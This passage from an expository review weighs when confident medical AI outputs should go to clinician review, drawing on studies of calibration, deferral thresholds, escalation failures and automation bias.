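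Expected harm can account for doubt about p by averaging over its possible values. Suppose an output has a stated confidence of 99.9%, but there is a 10% chance that the slide belongs to an unfamiliar group on which the AI is wrong 20% of the time. The overall chance of an error is then about 0.021, not 0.001. With the figures in the table, that is low enough for the AI to act alone at L = 1,000 but too high at L = 100,000. Doubt about p therefore strengthens the case for review more when the stakes are high, and no separate rule is needed.

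Some people would rather guard against the worst case than average over the possibilities. *Jev thinks "I don't know'', but doesn't say it* (2026) gives an example in which the chance that a statement is true lies between 0.400 and 0.767. A wrong action carries a loss of 100 and deferring a loss of 45. At worst, acting as if the statement were true has an expected loss of 60, and acting as if it were false 76.7, so the cautious choice is to defer. But the example treats the loss from deferring as known. Someone who assumes the worst about the AI should also assume the worst about q, and review may then no longer look like the safe option.

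Not knowing how accurate an AI is gives a reason for a temporary gate. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) build one into a clinical agent in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*. Clinicians review every case unless the agent's accuracy on the cases it would accept reaches 95% even at the lower end of the margin of error. Lonkar proposes a similar test for each critical type of error, because a high average score can hide a poor record on one of them. Both gates allow the AI to act autonomously once the evidence is good enough, whereas a hard gate based on criticality would still require human review.

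Yu and colleagues use unfamiliar data as the trigger for review. At ten other river stations, their software was wrong on between 34% and 83% of days, and a check for unfamiliar data sent every day to a reviewer. That policy had the lowest loss at eight of the ten stations, but only if the reviewers made no mistakes. Evidence has to settle how far clinical confidence scores can be trusted on rare and serious cases, but none of this makes p irrelevant.

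### If reviewers take more care over critical cases

A pathologist may look longer at a slide if they know it could decide whether someone has surgery. If that lowers q from 0.01 to 0.001, the limit at L = 100,000 falls from 0.0102 to 0.0012, and the output with p = 0.005 goes to review. Even if the careful reading takes three times as long, the limit is only 0.0016, so the output still goes to review.

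This is a good reason to use a separate q for critical cases, but not to ignore p, since an AI with an error rate of 0.0005 would make fewer errors than even the careful pathologist. The gate might also reduce the extra care. A pathologist who gets ten "critical" slides a week may study each one, but could come to treat them as routine if the gate sends two hundred a day.

A reviewer's reliability also changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the theory to this case and finds that the right comparison is with the expert's reliability at that moment. In principle, the same slide could go to a pathologist at nine in the morning but stay with the AI at the end of a long shift. Similarly, Jitkrittum and colleagues note that ranking cases by the first model's confidence works well if the second decider is equally good at all of them, but can send the wrong ones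 if that decider is a specialist. Measuring the actual effect of review on q requires studies of clinicians.

### If errors are catastrophic or come all at once

The calculation already includes a catastrophic error for one patient as a large L, but it doesn't distinguish independent errors from errors that affect many patients at once. If an AI handles 10,000 cases with p = 0.001, the expected number of errors is 10, and independent errors would rarely exceed 20. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a software fault that made every output wrong would also give an average of 10, but the hospital would get either no errors or 10,000.

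The two situations are equally bad if the total harm is the sum of the harm from each error. Most people would think the second is worse, which is reasonable, because ten thousand wrong reports could overwhelm the services that have to correct them, and patients might stop trusting the programme. The harm would then grow faster than the number of errors, and multiplying L for a single case by that number would understate it.

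However, reviewing every critical case takes more work than is needed to find a shared fault. If a fault makes one output in ten wrong, a random sample of 50 outputs has a 99.5% chance of containing at least one error, although somebody still has to recognise it. Regular spot checks should therefore catch most large faults early. Requiring review before the AI's output is used works better when the damage is immediate and can't be undone, as when an infusion pump acts on a wrong dose within minutes. Clinicians can share faults too, for instance if they all follow the same outdated guideline.

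### If review is valuable in itself

*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, argues that no such system should produce a final, unreviewable result, however well it performs. A patient may want a person to answer for the decision or explain it. The calculation can include this as a benefit, v. Review is then worthwhile when (p − q)L + v > r. If v is larger than r, review is worthwhile even when the clinician is only as accurate as the AI.

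This argument may be weakest where the stakes are highest. For a dosing decision with p = 0.005 and q = 0.01, where an error does the same harm whoever makes it, review is worthwhile at L = 1,000 if v is more than 25. At L = 100,000, v would have to be more than 520, because review adds 500 to the patient's expected harm instead of 5. The argument works at high stakes only if the value of having a human decide also rises with the stakes, which it may well do.

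One could also argue that patients have a right to a human decision, and that this right shouldn't be weighed against error rates. Comparing expected harms can't refute that. But it would be odd to impose this right on a patient who would prefer the more accurate answer. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* makes the less drastic demand that a patient or clinician be able to request a human review before anyone acts on the result. That requirement is compatible with letting most outputs stand.

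### Can harm and reviewers' time share a scale?

The calculation requires L and r to be in the same units. Most clinical harm isn't measured in time, and it may seem absurd or offensive to weigh a missed cancer against twenty minutes of a pathologist's time. The units do match in an experiment with AI reviewers in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), where checking a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error takes up ten hours. A full check therefore breaks even when 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

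Franc and colleagues accept that it is hard to weigh errors against reviews when the two have different units, and they show that a designer can avoid having to. A hospital could instead fix the highest error rate it will accept among the cases the AI handles, or the share of cases it wants the AI to handle. Like weighing errors against reviews, both approaches lead to a rule that ranks cases by expected harm and defers those above a cut-off. The hospital must still compare different harms to patients, but it doesn't have to compare them with staff time.

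Jitkrittum and colleagues note, though, that a cap on the share of cases deferred is equivalent to some penalty per deferral. If a hospital lets the AI act alone up to p = 0.03 when q is 0.01, it is implicitly treating one error as being as bad as 50 reviews.

A better reply is that reviewers' time matters mainly because other patients need it. *Queue & AI* (2026) values a reviewer's time by the extra waiting it causes for everything else in the queue. On that view, r is also a harm to patients, and the benefit to the patient whose slide gets a second look has to be weighed against the harm to the patients whose slides wait longer.

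This changes the result for very large L. If one unusually critical slide arrives in an ordinary queue, L rises while r stays at 20, so r soon becomes negligible relative to L. But if every slide in the queue might show a cancer, delay does more harm, and r rises with L. The ratio r/L then might not shrink at all, so a cancer laboratory could have as much reason to limit reviews as a clinic that handles minor complaints.

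## Can confidence be trusted on the most critical cases?

A designer usually has only the confidence score to estimate p from, where p is the chance that an output is wrong. If the score is too high on the cases where a mistake does the most harm, even a strict sliding threshold will let them skip human review. Studies from 2026 suggest that confidence often sorts common cases well, but that its performance on common cases is a poor guide to its performance on rare ones.

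### Where a confidence score comes from

A program that sorts slides into five classes typically gives each class a probability, and the highest one is its confidence score. These raw probabilities are often too close to 0 or 1, so engineers correct them using separate cases with known answers. If the program is right on 90% of the slides it scores at 0.98, they can lower those scores to 0.90.

A language model writes its diagnosis as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability. Averaging these probabilities gives a confidence score with almost no extra computation, but the score partly measures how predictable the wording is. Once a model has written "hepatocellular", the word "carcinoma" is almost certain to follow, which raises the average whether or not the patient has liver cancer.

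You can also prompt the model to rate its confidence as a number. When Qiu and colleagues did this with their clinical agent, more than 60% of the ratings were either 1.0 or 0.95. A hospital that wanted the agent to handle only the half of cases with the highest ratings would have had to choose at random among cases with the same rating.

Another method is to run the same case several times and see how often the diagnoses agree. Five runs take five times the computing and expose only errors that vary from run to run.

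Qiu and colleagues propose an alternative that needs one run. Their system prompts the same model to assess whether the history, examination and test results are sufficient to support a diagnosis, without showing it the agent's diagnosis or reasoning. The model gives a probability to each of five answers, from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient". The system corrects these probabilities for the model's general bias toward some answers, then averages them into a score between 0 and 1.

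Some confidence scores already reflect the stakes of the decision. *CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a score for emergency departments that combines the model's probabilities, the completeness of the patient's data, and the agreement between the measurements and the written notes. Training penalised underestimating a patient's urgency more heavily than overestimating it. A score of 0.9 from such a system may be a good basis for deferral, but it no longer means a 90% chance of being right, so a designer who adds a stricter threshold for critical cases partly counts the stakes twice.

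### How a good average hides a dangerous group

Suppose the AI calls all of the earlier 10,000 biopsies scored at 0.99 normal. If it is calibrated, about 100 of those calls are wrong. Suppose also that 200 of the biopsies come from patients with chronic bowel inflammation, and that 60 of the errors are in this group and 40 are among the other 9,800. The AI is then right 70% of the time for patients with inflammation, not 99%. Relabelling the scores can't fix this because both groups have the same score, so somebody has to think of checking the patients with inflammation separately.

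*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) gives a small example of how an overall average could hide overconfidence on one type of case. The study's language model was right every time under most test conditions, with an average confidence of 75–85%, so it was slightly underconfident overall. But when features of Alzheimer's disease competed with features of depression, it was right in only four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 73%. Nine trials are too few to establish much about the model.

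An AI can also be perfectly calibrated and still miss every case of a rare disease. If 20 in 10,000 patients have a certain cancer and the AI calls everyone normal with a confidence of 0.998, it is right 99.8% of the time, as its confidence implies, but it misses all 20 cancers. Calibration measures how often a confident "normal" is wrong, but not what share of cancers the AI confidently calls normal.

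The expected-harm calculation also uses the answer to the first question, but it includes the harm to these 20 patients. If a missed cancer does harm of 100,000, accepting the outputs without review has an expected harm of 200 per patient. If each review has a burden of 20 on the same scale, and we ignore false alarms, review is worthwhile when the clinician would catch more than a tenth of the cancers. The confidence of 0.998 is just the share of people who don't have the disease, so it isn't by itself a reason to skip review.

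### One cut-off for everyone, or one for each class

Singh and colleagues measured how badly a single cut-off can serve a rare class. They studied conformal prediction, in which a model outputs a set of possible answers and the designer chooses how often the set must contain the true one. With a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Set aside cases with known answers that the model has not trained on.
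2. For each case, subtract the probability the model gave to the true answer from 1. A high result means the model was far off.
3. Find the cut-off that 90% of these results fall at or below.
4. For a new patient, do the same subtraction for each possible answer, and include every answer whose result is at or below the cut-off.

If the set contains just one answer, the AI acts on it. If it contains both "disease" and "no disease", or neither, the case goes to a person.

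The guarantee holds on average over all patients, provided that new patients resemble the earlier ones. If 2% of patients have the disease, the sets could omit the true answer for all of them and still reach the 90% target by including it for about 92% of healthy patients.

Singh and colleagues found failures nearly this bad. Their 3,150 runs combined 15 datasets, seven types of model, three ways of handling calibration and ten random splits of the data. The sets were meant to contain the true answer 90% of the time, but on average they did so for only 30.5% of rare-class cases. In the worst example, which used data on air-pressure system failures in Scania trucks, they did so for 0.8%.

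The remedy is to carry out step 3 separately for each class, so that the cut-off for "disease" comes only from patients who have it. This raised average coverage of the rare class by 61.7 percentage points, to 92.2%, but it also raised the share of cases deferred from 12.5% to 38.3%. A version that took account of the penalties assigned to errors and reviews deferred 71.9%. Part of the improvement didn't need a reviewer. When a miss was penalized ten times as heavily as a false alarm, models predicted the rare class more readily and caught 80% of it without deferring any cases.

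It is unclear how far these figures apply to medicine. All the datasets are tables, and only three are medical. Even for mammography, the models used six measurements of calcium deposits rather than the images. The same reasoning should apply to clinical decisions, but the size of the gain may differ.

Setting separate cut-offs also requires enough examples of the rare class. Singh and colleagues recommend other methods when there are fewer than 50 examples, because a few unusual cases can move the cut-off a long way. The guarantee also applies only to each class as a whole, so sets that cover 90% of cancers could cover every case of the common types but miss every case of a rare, aggressive one.

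### A clinical agent that can defer everything

Qiu and colleagues tested their agent on 1,605 cases from four groups of patients. The agent runs on a small model with 4 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. For three of the groups, it questions a simulated patient and orders tests before submitting a diagnosis, while for the fourth it reads existing hospital records.

The best results came from 551 patients with one of seven common acute conditions. When the agent kept the half of cases with the highest evidence-sufficiency scores, 98.91% of its diagnoses were right, compared with 89.82% when it selected cases by token probabilities. That is three errors instead of 28 in about 275 accepted cases. Selecting cases by agreement across five runs was equally accurate but took about five times as much computation.

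Before going live, the agent must pass a 95% accuracy check on a hospital's local cases. The hospital first tests it with one run per patient and, if it fails, with five. If it fails again, clinicians review every case. Qiu and colleagues simulated this process 200 times for each group, using a different random sample as the local cases each time.

| Group | Cases | Right among the accepted half, one run | Most common result in the simulations |
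|---|---|---|---|
| Seven common acute conditions | 551 | 98.91% | One run was enough (98%) |
| Acute abdominal pain | 599 | 96.67% | Five runs needed (82%) |
| Cases from nine specialty groups | 274 | 55.47% | Everything deferred (100%) |
| Two types of liver cancer | 181 | 98.90% | Everything deferred (72%) |

Repeated runs helped most with abdominal pain, where they raised accuracy in the accepted half to 99%. One patient, for example, had gallstones and an inflamed gallbladder. The agent obtained the same ultrasound findings in all five runs, but missed the inflammation in the first and recognised it in the other four. The evidence-sufficiency score was high even in the first run because the agent had enough evidence, although it misread it.

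They didn't help enough with the cases from nine specialty groups, which missed even a lower target of 90%. A much stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, raised accuracy in the accepted half to 86%, still too low.

In the liver group, Qiu and colleagues also tested records without the radiologists' conclusions or without any imaging reports. The agent then gave some patients the same wrong diagnosis in run after run. All five runs use the same record, so if it lacks the decisive fact, their agreement doesn't show that the diagnosis is right. Without imaging reports, accuracy in the accepted half fell to 84.62%, and the protocol deferred every case in almost every simulation.

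The liver result of 98.90% accuracy is the most instructive for critical cases. Of the 181 patients, 156 had the more common cancer and 25 the rarer one. The agent accepted only cases of the more common cancer, so the result provides no evidence about how reliable high confidence is for the rarer one. When the researchers added more patients, so that 189 of 514 had the rarer cancer, accuracy in the accepted half dropped to 88.33%.

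### Confident reassurance and missed emergencies

In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the error that would matter most in an AI-only pathway. Their false reassurance rate is the share of patients with a bad outcome whom the model had confidently rated as low-risk. In the main task, small language models read hospital discharge summaries and predicted death within seven days, which occurred after 0.88% of about 323,000 hospital stays.

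With ordinary training, the predictions clustered near complete certainty, and two standard methods for estimating uncertainty hardly changed this. CURA adds two penalties during training, one for confident mistakes and one that pulls each patient's predicted risk towards the death rate among the 200 patients with the most similar notes. CURA had the lowest false reassurance rate on four of five tasks. On the seven-day task, it also generally missed fewer deaths than the other methods when each handled the same share of patients automatically, which is the fairer comparison.

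However, a high false reassurance rate doesn't prove that a model's confidence is wrong. Wang and colleagues calculate uncertainty from the predicted risk itself, so "low-risk and certain" amounts to a predicted risk below about 1.3%. A model that gave every patient the average risk of 0.88% would be well calibrated, yet it would falsely reassure every patient who died. With outcomes this rare, a model must be very good at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk patients to avoid falsely reassuring the few who are in danger.

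In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models hand over to a person when they should. They wrote 40 healthcare scenarios and turned them into 400 test cases, some with a missing fact, an outdated summary, contradictory information or a late warning sign. Each model could answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate to a human.

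Five open models, with 1.7 to 9.7 billion parameters, missed between 32% and 97% of the escalations that the benchmark required, even when told that a missed escalation was worse than an unnecessary one. The best model chose an acceptable action in 97% of the unaltered cases, so a test on those cases alone would have made it look safe. Average stated confidence ranged from 0.83 to 0.95 and was nearly the same for right and wrong decisions. Zheng and colleagues looked for a confidence cut-off that would improve the decisions, but the best policy they found left every decision unchanged.

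Some alarming failures came with high confidence. One patient disclosed active suicidal thoughts after a visit, but the smallest model drafted a note describing the patient as improved, with a confidence of 0.90. Another model identified the danger in conflicting potassium results but declined to answer instead of escalating, with a confidence of 0.95. Correcting that model's diagnostic confidence would not fix the error, because the error was in its choice of action.

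Simple text rules for contradictions, missing facts and danger signs cut missed escalations to 12–24%. But the rules matched "shortness of breath" and not "dyspnea", the medical term for it, and they missed all 30 rephrased warnings in a separate test. The cases are also synthetic, and one researcher decided which of them required escalation, so the percentages aren't estimates of what would happen in a hospital.

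### Do stronger models know when they are wrong?

Most of these studies used small models, which hospitals can run on their own computers but which lag far behind the best models. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested a frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, in September 2026. On 1,373 examination-style questions, the model's confidence was at least 0.9 for 93.2% of its answers, and 85.9% of those answers were correct. These high-confidence answers included about three-quarters of its errors (180 of 237).

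For 162 questions, the correct response was "I don't know or cannot answer". GPT-6 Sol chose it only 8.6% of the time, so these questions account for about 148 of its errors, including at least half of the confident ones. The test is somewhat artificial (some questions concerned an organ that doesn't exist), but similar situations are fairly common in clinical practice, such as when a patient's record lacks the test result that would settle the diagnosis.

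GPT-6 Sol's confidence scores were more useful for ranking its answers than as estimates of how likely each answer was to be right. It answered 82.7% of these questions correctly overall, and 94.2% of the 53% on which it was most confident. Jev, the study's main subject, is a model that gives probabilities for a fixed list of answers. It was better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol on the examination questions, but a hospital requiring the same accuracy from both models could have accepted no more answers from Jev than from GPT-6 Sol. On 915 difficult published cases, GPT-6 Sol was right on 91.1% of the answers it gave with a confidence of at least 0.9.

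Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) reported more encouraging results in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*. They gave the models 52 patient descriptions and a list of possible diagnoses that included the right one. GPT-6 Sol was at least 90% confident on 44% of the descriptions, and all of those answers were right. Jev did worse. Its answers with a confidence of at least 0.90 were 98.5% right on rheumatology examination questions but 84.6% right on the patient descriptions, so it is risky to carry a cut-off from one task to another.

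Results on images are less promising. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared three models on 318 cases. The models' average confidence in their top diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5, and it hardly changed between cases that dermatologists found easy and hard. The study advises against using these scores to decide which patients to refer. Using a larger model does not seem to be enough to improve calibration. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that larger models in three open families were no better calibrated than smaller ones on questions about medical images.

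Frontier models can often rank their answers usefully by confidence, although a stated confidence of 0.95 may not mean a 95% chance of being correct. A hospital can correct the number with local data. But it can't get a figure for critical errors from these studies, because the two GPT-6 Sol studies count dangerous and harmless errors the same.

### How many error-free cases would be enough?

Suppose an AI's true error rate is e. The chance that it gets n independent cases right in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible at the 95% level, set this chance to 5% and solve for e, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* does for side effects in small trials:

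e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, no errors in 300 cases means that the error rate is probably below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without an error, which is Lonkar's figure, or about 4,700 cases if there is a single error. GPT-6 Sol made no errors in rheumatology, but it gave only 23 answers, so its true error rate on such answers could be as high as 12%.

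The rule also explains why, when Qiu and colleagues raised the target from 95% to 98%, their protocol deferred every case in more than 85% of simulations for the two groups of acute patients. Each simulation used 300 local cases, of which the agent accepted about 150. Even with no errors in 150 cases, the rule gives an upper limit of 3/150, or 2%, which is all that a 98% target allows, so one error was enough to fail.

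The cases have to be of the right kind. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which is about drug safety, notes that the rule applies to subgroups as well, each with its own n. Three thousand correct outputs on common conditions put no useful limit on the error rate for a rare one. To limit the share of cancers that an AI misses, the n that counts is the number of cancers. In the English breast-screening data used to test CoDoC, about 1 woman in 62 had cancer, which gives these approximate numbers:

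| Miss rate to rule out | Cancers needed, with none missed | Women screened to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 1,900 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 19,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 187,000 |

A hospital may not need the last row. If 1% of patients have a cancer and the AI misses fewer than 1 in 10 of them, fewer than 1 patient in 1,000 has a missed cancer, and 30 cancers are enough to show this. As with COBIx's "normal" outputs, though, the same miss rate is far more dangerous where disease is common.

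Hospitals can collect test cases faster by pooling confirmed cases from their archives instead of waiting for new ones. This works for cancers that every large hospital sees, but for a finding that turns up a few times a year in a whole country, even 30 cases may take years to collect. A substantial change to the AI could mean testing it on all of them again. Archives also contain only the cases that somebody recognised, so they probably leave out some of the hardest.

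A count of "no errors" is also meaningful only if somebody looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about treatments, and asks how thoroughly and for how long harm was looked for. When an AI clears a patient and nobody rereads the slide, a missed cancer may not come to light for years, perhaps at another hospital. An AI-only pathway can therefore appear error-free just because nobody is checking. To count its cases towards the 3,000, a hospital would have to reread a random sample of confident all-clears or follow the patients long enough for missed disease to appear.

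When there are too few cases, a high confidence score is a weak reason to let the AI act alone. But the shortage affects clinicians too. By the same arithmetic, a pathologist who has seen five examples of a rare cancer and recognised all five could still be missing as many as 45% of cases.

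## Does clinician review make confident AI outputs safer?

Sending a critical case to a clinician helps only if q, the chance that the decision is still wrong after review, is far enough below p to justify the review. Experiments with clinicians suggest that q depends heavily on what the reviewer sees and when they see it.

### Three kinds of review

In an independent read, the clinician examines the case and records a decision before seeing the AI's output. In an assisted read, the clinician examines the case while seeing the AI's output. In a sign-off, the clinician approves a finished report, perhaps without reopening the slide or scan.

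Suppose an AI confidently reports a biopsy as normal but has missed a small cancer in one corner. A pathologist who reads the slide independently should find the cancer about as often as in ordinary work. The same pathologist may search less thoroughly if the screen shows "normal, 0.99". A pathologist who signs off the report without opening the slide can't find the cancer, because the report contains no sign of it, but can still catch a "normal" result that contradicts the endoscopy or a report filed under the wrong patient.

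An independent read does not settle how to resolve disagreements between the clinician and the AI. If the clinician then sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision, the pressure to agree with it returns.

### Few errors to catch, many right answers to spoil

The argument for an override concerns outputs the AI is confident about. Most of these are right, so a reviewer has few errors to correct and many chances to introduce new ones. Let c be the share of the AI's errors that review corrects, and s the share of its right answers that review turns into wrong ones. Then

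q = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)s.

Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, and a reviewing clinician corrects a fraction c of its wrong answers but makes a fraction s of its right answers wrong. Review lowers the error rate only if pc is greater than (1 − p)s. If the AI is wrong 30% of the time, c has to be more than 2.3 times s. If it is wrong 1% of the time, c has to be more than 99 times s, so a clinician who corrects half of the AI's errors must make fewer than about 1 in 200 of its right answers wrong.

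The formula weights all errors equally, so it is too strict for all-clears, where a hospital may accept many false positives for each cancer found. But it shows why an ordinary trial of AI assistance can't establish whether clinician review makes confident outputs safer. Such a trial mixes confident outputs with low-confidence ones, and all the benefit of review may come from the low-confidence ones, which any sensible rule would send to a clinician anyway.

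### What clinicians do when the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each of 50 mammograms. The researchers had actually made up the suggestions. They made the first ten correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

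In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% chose to do, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

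Physicians' diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% with error-free AI recommendations and 73.3% when the recommendations for three of the six cases contained errors, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The loss on those three cases was probably nearer 28 points, because the other three had no errors. The physicians' training and freedom to ignore the AI therefore didn't protect them very well from its errors.

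Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, so they can't show whether a clinician who sees a wrong output does worse than one who sees no output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that included a no-output baseline, and wrong recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below it. The review also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check. This weakens the case for an override, since a rare and serious diagnosis is often difficult to confirm.

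### When the AI stands aside

One response to automation bias is to hide the AI outputs that are likely to mislead. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians from nine US states, using 45 written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them. The clinicians decided whether to give the standard treatment for each condition.

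Every clinician worked through nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw an AI's score for each of the three conditions. The remaining 134 saw the same scores except where the AI was likely to mislead them. In those instances, they saw the message "the model defers to you" instead. The AI combined a chest X-ray model with one that used patient records, and neither was a language model.

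The results below cover only the 28 of 135 predictions that the AI mostly got wrong. A false negative here is a condition that the clinician left untreated.

| Outcome | No AI | Wrong output shown | Output withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negatives | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False positives | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Seeing a wrong output lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points. Withholding it brought false positives back to normal but left false negatives about as high as before, and undertreatment may be the more harmful error in these patients. The 7-point gap in accuracy between withholding the output and having no AI could be due to chance, but the rise in false negatives was statistically significant.

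The clinicians may have taken the AI's deferral to mean "no", although each had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean that. The conditions with visible scores may also have come to mind more easily. False negatives rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by only 2 among those who had. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

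Jabbour and colleagues chose which outputs to hide by looking up the patients' known diagnoses, which no working system can do. They also hid a few correct outputs so that the selection would be imperfect. A real confidence score would miss some of the errors, especially the confident ones. The study was an online survey that took about 20 minutes, and a doctor with a real patient might be more careful or more rushed.

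On its own, the AI was correct about 10% of the time on these predictions, so clinicians who saw its wrong output still corrected nearly half of its errors. The 50% figure is therefore not a reason to leave the AI unreviewed. The main results don't show how many of its correct outputs clinicians changed to incorrect ones.

The rise in false negatives also matters for how a hospital words the message clinicians see when a gate sends them a case. When clinicians read that the AI deferred because it was unsure, they may take the missing prediction as information about the patient. A pathologist has less reason to do so if the gate sends every possible cancer for review. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test a message giving that reason for the referral.

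### Clinicians with AI against AI alone

Clinicians who do better with an AI than without it may still do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI across all fields. On average, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the people alone or the AI alone.

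The same researchers had found this pattern in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in that analysis, combining people with AI improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations over people alone where people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered it by 0.54 where the AI was better. These averages cover tasks as different as writing and diagnosis, so they don't show how much a pathologist would add to a slide classifier. In medicine, *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which language models improved clinicians' results on several diagnostic measures, though the effects varied widely and there was a substantial risk of publication bias.

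Four clinical experiments with language models allow a direct comparison. In the first, GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). The second used the same cases and found that a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the physician's did help (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*). The third gave 46 physicians dermatology questions and a Llama 4 model that cited its sources (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*). The fourth tested GPT-5 on difficult kidney cases (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*).

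| Experiment | Model | Clinicians without it | Clinicians with it | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4, customised | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout, with search | 71% | 83% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The AI alone had the highest score every time, though in Everett's trial its lead could be due to chance. The 87% for Llama 4 is calculated from the counts of right and wrong answers in Chanda's paper.

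In a JAMA essay in August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued that once an AI is consistently better than physicians, a human who checks its work is likely to make it worse, according to Medical Economics. They blame loss of skill and a tendency to override algorithms, which is strongest among highly trained experts. One of the four runs an AI health company, and another has investments in that company and in OpenAI. They make an exception for radiology, epocrates reports, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists.

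The comparison probably favours the AI. In most of these experiments, someone had already gathered and written down the relevant facts, which is a large part of a doctor's work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from written cases or structured tasks rather than live consultations. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which language models beat the human comparison group in only a third of head-to-head tests, and less often as the tasks became more realistic.

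However, the trials in the table tested old models. The newest is GPT-5, while Vaccaro and colleagues already used GPT-6 Astra to read papers. If newer models make fewer errors and clinicians stay the same, the formula becomes harder to satisfy, because clinicians have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

### When human and AI errors differ

Review can still help if clinicians tend to be right where the AI is wrong. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, reanalysed seven clinical studies in which clinicians decided alone, then saw the AI's output and decided again. Their counts are enough to calculate c and s for each study.

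| Task | AI alone right | AI's errors the clinician had right at first | AI's errors corrected in the end (c) | AI's right answers spoiled (s) | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 80% | 73% | 66% | 20% | 77% |
| Heart tracings | 70% | 33% | 29% | 17% | 66% |
| Spine X-rays | 78% | 78% | 86% | 11% | 88% |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 83% | 57% | 49% | 16% | 78% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 81% | 46% | 39% | 10% | 80% |
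| Ulcerative colitis | 80% | 73% | 63% | 10% | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions | 73% | 52% | 42% | 5% | 80% |

In three of the studies (spine X-rays, ulcerative colitis and colorectal lesions), the final decisions were better than those of either the clinicians or the AI alone. The clinicians in these studies were initially at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and clinicians who kept their own answer when the AI disagreed were wrong more often than right. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap".

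Only the spine and colorectal studies used a real AI, and they differ on how much human and AI errors overlap. The orthopaedists were right about 79% of the time overall and 78% of the time on the spine X-rays the AI got wrong, so their errors were almost unrelated to the AI's, though the study used only 12 images. The endoscopists were right on 77% of colorectal lesions overall but only 52% of those the AI got wrong, so they and the AI misjudged many of the same lesions.

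The highest ratio of c to s in the table, about 8 for the spine X-rays, is far below the 99 needed for an AI with a 1% error rate. If the endoscopists' rates applied to 1,000 confident outputs, ten of them wrong, review would correct about four errors and spoil about 54 right answers. If all 1,000 outputs were all-clears, review would still do more good than harm as long as a missed cancer was more than 13 times as harmful as a false alarm, leaving aside the reviewers' time. The rates would probably be somewhat different, because people who know that an AI is nearly always right would overrule it less, and so both correct and spoil fewer of its answers.

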